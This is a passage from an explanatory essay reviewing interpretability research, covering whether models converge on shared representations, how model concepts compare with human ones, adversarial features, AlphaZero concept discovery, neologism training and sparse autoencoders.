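Here $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model A, and $n$ is the number of items. A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both models. The measure can also compare a vision model with a language model if each picture has a caption. For example, if $k$ is 10 and three of the ten pictures nearest to a lighthouse photo have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse caption, that pair contributes 0.3.

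Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a wide range of vision tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, the representations of language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to those of vision models, although the language models had not been trained on images. The team offers three possible explanations: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions, especially in larger models. They conjecture that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's allegory of the cave.

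In one case, statistics about which colour words occur together in text and statistics about which colours occur together in images each produced roughly the arrangement of colours found in human perception.

The highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Some of the gap may come from captions that omit most of what a picture shows, since agreement rose when the captions were more detailed. Their mathematical argument assumes an ideal world where pictures and sentences both record every event without loss.

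The most serious challenge is that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With a fixed number of test items, longer lists of activations produce more accidental similarity. Deeper models also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data so that each picture went with a random caption, recomputing the score many times, and counting only similarity above the shuffled scores.

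After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, but agreement about the distances between them did not. The neighbour measure is also much less prone to inflation, since unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ on average for $k$ neighbours and $n$ items, or 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,001 items. So models seem to converge on which items are close together, but not on how all the items are arranged. A maintainer might reasonably try reusing one model's label for a tight group of related items in another model, but should not expect the groups to be arranged in the same way.

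Others dispute what the remaining similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but questions whether the models alone can explain it, because a representation also depends on the data researchers feed in. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts a shared structure but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that representations can't be converging on the statistics in Huh's argument, because those statistics are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation and recommends studying what representations do in a task.

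Models may also form similar concepts because they learned from photographs that people took and texts that people wrote, rather than because they are converging on the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues concede that developers' wish to imitate human reasoning may push models in the same direction. The cause doesn't matter to a maintainer as long as the shared concepts are human ones, but models could agree with each other and still differ from people.

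### Which one doesn't belong?

Psychologists can find out which things people consider similar by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. The two that remain count as a similar pair. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 4.7 million such choices about pictures of 1,854 objects with choices derived from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they paired the two with the most similar activations near the network's output and recorded the third as its odd one out.

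They then looked for a small set of dimensions, such as "round" or "food-related", that could reproduce the choices when every object was given a score on each. Reproducing people's choices took 68 dimensions, and reproducing the network's took 70. The similarities between objects implied by the two sets of dimensions had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from whom, judged that most of the human ones were about meaning, while far more of the network's were about appearance or a mix of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, though it was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on images with captions.

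Mahner and colleagues also checked whether the labels given to the network's dimensions were accurate. They used heatmaps to show which part of a picture raised its score, and an image generator to produce pictures with extreme scores. Both methods seemed to confirm the labels, but a direct comparison with people did not. On a dimension related to animals, the network gave some animals very low scores and gave cages and mesh high ones. A maintainer who relied on the heatmaps would have accepted the label "animal" and would not have expected an empty cage to score high.

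VGG-16 is old, and a single correlation doesn't show where models and people disagree. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested newer vision models on odd-one-out questions that 473 people had answered. The questions came at three levels: choosing among broadly different categories, making fine distinctions within one category, and spotting where a category ends. Random guessing would match the majority answer a third of the time.

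| Level | One person against the rest | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Within one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Category boundary | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

Most models found category boundaries about as well as people did, which is unsurprising for those that learned to classify images. On broad categories, the worst barely beat guessing. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example from this work in which most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat because of surface features such as background colour and texture. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models capture similarity among closely related things but lose the larger structure. This overstates how well models handle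 closely related things, since most of the original models also fell well short of people within categories. People agreed with each other only 62% of the time on the broad questions, so "the human concept" is a majority view.

The last column shows that further training can partly correct the difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one vision model to fit human choices, used it to label a large new set of picture triplets, and fine-tuned other models on the labels. One model had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, but after retraining it placed them closer to other animals. On the broad questions, the retrained models matched the majority more often than a typical person does, since individuals often disagree with the majority. Within categories, they still did worse than people. Retraining also improved results in 32 of 40 tests of learning a category from one labelled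 picture. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, did about as well as the better original vision models, so language training alone had not removed the difference. The main experiments measured agreement and accuracy, but did not test whether people could explain a retrained model's features more easily.

### Robins and penguins

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used data from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, for instance how typical a robin is of birds. The researchers took the representations of these words from more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion weights, and sorted them with k-means, a standard algorithm, into as many groups as people had used.

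The models' groups resembled the human categories, with an average score of about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models matched people's judgments of typicality only weakly. If a model's concept of a bird were like a person's, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and reached 0.38 for a version of BERT, an older model built to analyse text rather than generate it. A maintainer could guess from a feature labelled "bird" roughly which items a model groups together, but not which ones it treats as most typical.

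Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning, which they score as:

$$L = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

The term $I(X;C)$ is the information, in bits, that an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they form one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each is in its own group. $D$ is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group, which shrinks as groups get smaller, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A low $L$ means few, tight groups. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people tolerate untidy categories because these support flexible reasoning.

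This conclusion goes further than the evidence. K-means works by making $D$ small, so its groups had an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The score also had no clear relation to how well the models did on a general knowledge test. The findings on categories and typicality are better supported, but they describe distances between word representations. A model might still answer correctly when asked whether robins or penguins are more typical birds.

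In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that networks track real regularities, but often through variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject, and that their competence consists of many fragments that are each reliable locally. This "fractured understanding" hypothesis fits most of these results. If it is right, a maintainer could name a fragment correctly and still be wrong about how far the name applies.

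### Will better models be easier to read?

If stronger models have sharper concepts, some of these mismatches could disappear as models improve. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a curve that Olah, an interpretability researcher, sketched of how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient has a clear meaning. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human-level performance, their concepts become crisper and interpretability improves. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien", and interpretability falls again. Hubinger suspected that this last fall reflects only the limits of unaided humans, and that people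 with AI assistance might keep up.

In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah described the curve as a "vague intuition" made for a talk in about 2017 and asked people not to take it too seriously. It was based on observations of image classifiers. Among models that recognise handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. AlexNet, a much larger network, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and InceptionV1 seemed clearer still. Olah said these observations were not rigorous or systematic, and listed other possible causes. Small models may overfit (learn accidental details of their training data), or the clearer networks may have less superposition.

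A proper test would need one measure of interpretability for models of every size, such as how well people can predict a feature's response to new inputs from a description of it. That score would have to drop between the simplest models and slightly larger ones to support the first fall, then recover in stronger models trained on the same data to support the rise. Researchers would also have to show that weak models use mixtures of rough cues where strong ones use the concept itself, since less overfitting or less superposition would produce the same recovery. The final fall is the hardest to establish. Researchers would need to find features that reliably predict a model's behaviour but that experts still can't describe after a serious attempt, preferably in a field where the model outperforms them, as with chess concepts beyond human practice. Without such evidence, they couldn't tell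 an alien concept from a human one that nobody had recognised yet.

The rise is in doubt even for vision. A participant in the same discussion linked to a later paper titled *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

The curve may start differently in language models. Neel Nanda, whose team decoded the modular addition network, objected that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, the opposite of what Olah found in small image models. One reply was that today's large language models might still be in the valley. That would reconcile Nanda's observation with the curve, but it also makes the curve hard to refute. Another participant suggested that the curve might hold for the total amount of ability people can explain, rather than the share, because tiny transformers are understandable but do very little. Olah thinks superposition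 matters most in language models and that the case is quite different from vision.

Shani and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that interpretability rises with model size. A BERT model with 340 million weights matched human categories at least as well as models a hundred times its size. This evidence is indirect, because the models also differed in design and the comparison measured agreement with human categories rather than interpretability. A larger network might also have neurons for finer concepts, which would be easier to name individually, but maintainers would have many more of them to check.

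It is also unclear where the final decline in interpretability should begin. GPT-3 was already better than people at some things and worse at others, so a language model doesn't reach human level at a single moment. Its concepts could be confused in one subject, familiar in another and alien in a third.

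## Why do some learned abstractions seem unintuitive, and can people learn them?

Olah's curve ends with concepts beyond human practice, but a feature can also seem unintuitive for more ordinary reasons. The model may rely on a real pattern that people overlook, or training may have produced a muddled feature that happens to give the right answers. The model may also have found something experts don't know, or people may be able to grasp the concept but have no word for it. The remedy depends on the cause, and a maintainer who mistakes a muddled feature for a discovery could spend weeks studying something that a different training method would have prevented.

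### Patterns that people overlook

Changing the pixels of a dog photo by amounts too small to see can make an image classifier label it a cat. Many researchers had treated such images, called adversarial examples, as aberrations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the changes exploit patterns that do help to tell dogs from cats.

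Their definitions use two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ gives each image $x$ a number, scaled to average zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images. The feature is also robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

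$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on ordinary photos of dogs ($y = 1$) and −0.3 on those of cats, which makes it useful for telling them apart. If an attacker can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction with a change people can't see, its average on dogs can fall to −0.2, which indicates a cat. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over fragile features like this one.

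To test whether fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they took a photo of a dog, picked another class, say cat, and adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled the photo a cat. They then stored it as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered photos with correct labels.

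| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the last row, every dog is labeled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would get real dogs wrong. The new network must have learned largely from the invisible changes, and what it learned worked on normal photos.

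Different networks also seem to learn the same fragile features, even when no person sees them. Among five network designs, the ones that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use fragile but predictive features, and a network trained on them learned nothing that carried over to normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. Gabriel Goh found that visible features account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, that features are truly useful only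 if a network can also learn good general representations from them alone. In support of the original claim, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images contain fragile but predictive features that look like noise when isolated.

So some incomprehensible features are real regularities and others are faults. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and whether a feature counts as "fragile" depends on which changes people choose to treat as small. Ilyas and colleagues also inferred from these features' fragility that people can't understand them, without trying to teach anyone the features.

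Teaching looks unpromising when people can't see the pattern at all. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the data can be changed instead. They rewrote each training image to keep only the features used by a network that had been trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on the rewritten images then produced a network that was much harder to fool. Discarding the other features can reduce accuracy, since they were useful. If a maintainer keeps them, a tidy explanation in terms of ears and tails will be incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues warn that explanation methods designed to produce tidy pictures hide features the model relies on.

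### One skull, two networks

Training can also make a model's abstractions unintuitive. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. Fractured means that one concept is split into disconnected pieces, each used in a different context. Entangled means that unrelated behaviours interfere with each other, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background. They compare this to spaghetti code full of copied and pasted logic. To fix a bug in such code, a maintainer has to find every copy.

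Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which shows everything the network can do. Each neuron's activation across all the pixels also forms a picture, so a person can see the whole computation.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site varied their networks to make the next generation. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error.

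The bred and trained networks produce skulls that look the same, but their internal structures differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork with no symmetry until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network adjusts the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing any single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

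Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is orderly and only looks messy because people are viewing it in the wrong coordinates, as was the case with the networks that multiply by adding exponents. They looked at the main directions of variation across neurons instead of single neurons, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The disorder remained, which makes a simple rotation of the coordinates an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a more complicated change of variables.

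The comparison is also weak because it covers only three pictures and because people guided every generation of the bred networks. People like symmetry, and in the skull's ancestry symmetry came first, then a face, then a skull. Kumar and colleagues think this order explains much of the result. In an earlier experiment, the same breeding algorithm produced more bloated networks when it was given a finished Picbreeder image as a fixed target and no people made the choices. Kumar and colleagues suspect that learning everything at once harms language models. A model that is trained on calculus before it can add reliably may develop a separate way of doing arithmetic for calculus problems.

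It is much less certain whether large models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence, and it could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These are a handful of trials on old models, and the word task may be harder because replacing words affects the grammar. Kumar and colleagues add that the fracture may persist even when such a failure disappears. That is possible, so only examining a model's internals can show whether it is fractured.

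Evidence from inside models is mixed on whether their representations are fractured. Researchers found that a network trained on Othello moves tracked the board with many narrow rules, such as one that applies only if a particular square has just been played and two others are occupied. Kumar and colleagues also count the approximate path in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition as a sign of fracture. But the same model used its feature for adding a 6 to a 9 in several unrelated settings, and a fractured model should not reuse features this way.

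*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) offers further counterevidence from small transformers trained on artificial sequences whose hidden structure is made of independent parts. A network could track every combination of the parts or track each part separately. For five parts with three possible values each, tracking combinations takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ numbers, while tracking the parts separately takes only $5 \times 2 = 10$. The transformers learned to track them separately. Standard training can therefore keep unrelated things apart when the data divides cleanly, though most human text probably doesn't.

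If disorder makes the abstractions unintuitive, new vocabulary would only name the fragments, and training the network differently is the better remedy. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak et al., 2026) presents a first version of such training. A second network, the "unified factored organizer", learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activations easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. When such a network learned to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its neurons followed the butterfly's structure more closely than those of an ordinarily trained network.

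They also tried it on division modulo 97, where one ordinary transformer needed about 79,000 training steps before it suddenly generalised. With the fastest version of the organizer, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps as without it. This speedup is impressive, but it doesn't measure readability, and the experiments didn't test whether people could maintain the resulting networks more easily. Nobody has tested the method on a large language model.

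### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. Either the deeper layers use other concepts, or they hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

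Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the team took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rated lower, and recorded the network's activations after each move $t$, written $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$. They then searched for a direction $v$ that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation:

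$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{for every } t$$

$\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, and making it small sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. An all-zero $v$ also satisfies the inequality, so the search has to exclude it. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they focused on positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

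Most of the resulting directions were of no use, and the team removed them with two filters. The first tested whether a direction could be taught. For each direction, the team collected other positions where the same inequality held and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in such positions. If the direction represented a real concept, this training should help the earlier version in positions it had not trained on, and help it more than training on random positions would. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

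The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to reconstruct each $v$ from the main directions of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction regardless of how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also pass, so passing doesn't prove that no person had thought of it.

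Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanations and were not told which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
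| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation across concepts gives at least 0.3 for gains and losses spread this way. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

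A more serious gap is that Schut and colleagues had no comparison group for the grandmasters, although they compared their student networks with others that practised on random AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. Each player also worked on different concepts, so no concept has been tested on more than one person.

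In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop elsewhere, provoking an enemy pawn to advance and attack it, and then retreats to the same central square. The pawn's advance weakens the enemy king's position, so AlphaZero can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the advantage. That sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

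Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. A player may therefore learn to find the moves before anyone can state the idea behind them. Learning of this kind would help a maintainer predict the model, but the maintainer would have no explanation to write down for a colleague.

Teaching also depends on the student. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected these ideas to be just within their reach, and few maintainers can call on experts of that calibre. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a language model could teach its own concepts in conversation, using quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. Researchers would then check whether the person can predict the concept's value on new examples. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*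 (2025) reports a discouraging early result from a study in which people practised on electrical circuits and then tackled related problems in two other domains. Explanations generated by a language model were not good enough to teach them the general strategy for choosing informative examples.

### New words for model concepts

The grandmasters could learn the concepts without words because chess players are used to learning from positions. In other fields, people need some way to refer to a concept, and the obvious word may be misleading. In 2017 OpenAI found an activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest giving it a new label, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't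 found. They argue that people and models need new shared terms, just as people needed a new word and came up with "doomscrolling". They don't expect that making models larger will be enough to make their concepts match people's, since models that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. But they point out that without the word "house", people would have to repeat its definition constantly and could not form "houseboat". They are mostly arguing that new words are convenient and can be combined, which doesn't make the concepts themselves any easier to understand.

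One method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary. The model converts every word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training adjusts only the new word's embedding. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before when nobody uses the word. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred answers.

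Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a family of open models from Google. In the first test, the model never produced answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words when asked to. Replacing "ensure" in the request with a new word made many more answers long enough. In another test, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9 and nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. A new word for "diverse" raised that chance sharply.

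Both tests convey a human idea to the model, but a maintainer more often needs to understand the model's ideas. To capture what Gemma treats as good, Hewitt and colleagues had it score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. Gemma wrote effusive prose when asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, and sometimes refused when asked for the opposite. It gave the two groups of answers average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4. The researchers didn't test whether the word helped anyone predict Gemma's judgments.

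In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model, Gemma, what the words meant. On average, using the new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Replacing the word with Gemma's own description of it moved Gemma 83% of the way, while the best single-word synonym Gemma suggested moved it only 39%.

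Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and Kim's team calls "lack" a machine-only synonym because an English speaker would not expect it to mean "brief".

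Replacing a word with its description is a sensible check, but it tests how the description affects the model, not how a reader understands it. A description can steer the model and still mislead a maintainer. Gemma described the word for wrong answers in terms of truncated sentences, missing words and random characters, without mentioning that the answers were wrong.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

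A maintainer who finds an unreadable feature won't know at first which cause applies, and several may apply at once. The experiments suggest some checks, but nobody seems to have tried them together on one model. If a feature predicts well on new data but an invisible change to the input reverses it, it is probably a fragile regularity. The maintainer can change the data or training to remove it, or keep it for its accuracy. If several components do the same job in different contexts, or one change disturbs unrelated behaviours, the structure is more likely at fault. Studying each fragment may help with an urgent repair, but a lasting improvement probably requires different training.

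A concept is worth teaching to people when examples of it help a weaker model on cases it hasn't practised, since that suggests the concept contains real knowledge. Experts can then try to learn it, and a comparison group would show whether they have learned that concept or just a general habit. A new word for the concept is most useful once people can predict when it applies and have had to explain it repeatedly. A word coined earlier can still be used to control the model, as long as nobody mistakes it for an explanation.

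All these checks assume the maintainer has isolated a single concept. If superposition has mixed several concepts together, or the tools have divided the network in the wrong places, an orderly concept can look incoherent.

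## In what units can a model be read?

Better units can make a description much shorter, as exponents did for the networks that learned to multiply. A maintainer could describe a language model in terms of its neurons, directions in its activation space, or pieces of its weights. Good units keep the same meaning from one input to the next, and only a few of them matter for any one input.

Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are built into the model, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a single neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron in Google's smallest Gemma 3 model that responds to web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to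 mathematical notation and everyday prose. A label that listed both kinds of text would be accurate but would hardly help anyone predict when the neuron will next be active.

### Three features in two numbers

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, in which overlapping directions let features outnumber neurons. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is French, contains code, or is about sport. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

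$$v_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The model records several features by adding their directions, and it reads one back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction.

| Features present | Stored numbers | French | Code | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
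| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model replaces negative readings with zero, as many neurons do, it recovers a feature perfectly when that feature occurs alone. When two features occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only when features rarely occur together, which is plausible for text, since most possible topics are absent from any one sentence. The first stored number changes with all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account, describes a larger version of this problem, in which Anthropic trained a small network to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

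But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. The simplest is that the model has enough neurons for its features, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. If two neurons represent French as (0.71, 0.71) and code as (0.71, −0.71), the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. Rotating the coordinates would separate these two features, but no rotation can give three independent features their own coordinates when there are only two. To separate all three, researchers need a description with more entries than the model has neurons.

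### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such a description. It takes an activation $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and rewrites it as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary that usually has many more than $d$ entries:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ gives the strength of each dictionary entry, most of them zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one entry. The result $\hat{x}$ is a copy of $x$ built from those directions. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, which in the classic version minimises this loss:

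$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared distance measures how poor the copy is, and the sum penalizes having many active entries. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training trades for a shorter description. In the example above, the three directions add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) is both $v_1$ and $2v_1 + v_2 + v_3$. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the short one and $4\lambda$ for the long one. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest entries.

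Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should learn. A person or another model labels an entry after reading texts that activate it. Researchers at Anthropic found readable entries in a one-layer model in 2023, and Anthropic (2024) reported eight months later that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

### Tracing a calculation

An autoencoder describes the state of the model at one place. To follow a calculation, a maintainer also needs to know how features in one layer produce features in the next. Researchers use transcoders for this. A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to turn the input of an MLP into that MLP's output, so it stands in for the calculation instead of copying a state:

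$$\text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

With the MLPs replaced, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. They run the model and record how much each attention head drew from each position, then hold those amounts fixed. After the same treatment of a few smaller operations, only multiplication and addition remain between one active feature and the next. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is then

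$$\text{contribution}_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that each unit of it adds to the target. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has activation 2 and each unit adds 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has weight 1.2. The graph runs from the words of the prompt to the candidate answers, and researchers delete the weak edges so that people can read it.

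Anthropic used attribution graphs to find the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Each graph covers one prompt, and because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the attention heads moved information between token positions.

### Where dictionaries go wrong

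The copy is never exact. In the three-feature example, an encoder that only measures the activation along each of the three directions gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when French and code occur together, and the copy is half as long as the original. In an attribution graph, researchers add the missing part back as an "error" node, so that the copy plus the error equals the original. Nobody can label such a node, so a maintainer who traces a fault to one learns only that the dictionary does not capture the cause.

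Entries can also stay inactive on cases that their labels cover. David Chanin and colleagues call one form of this "absorption". An entry for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate entry for that word already carries the information. The label "starts with S" then looks right on most examples but fails on a few common words.

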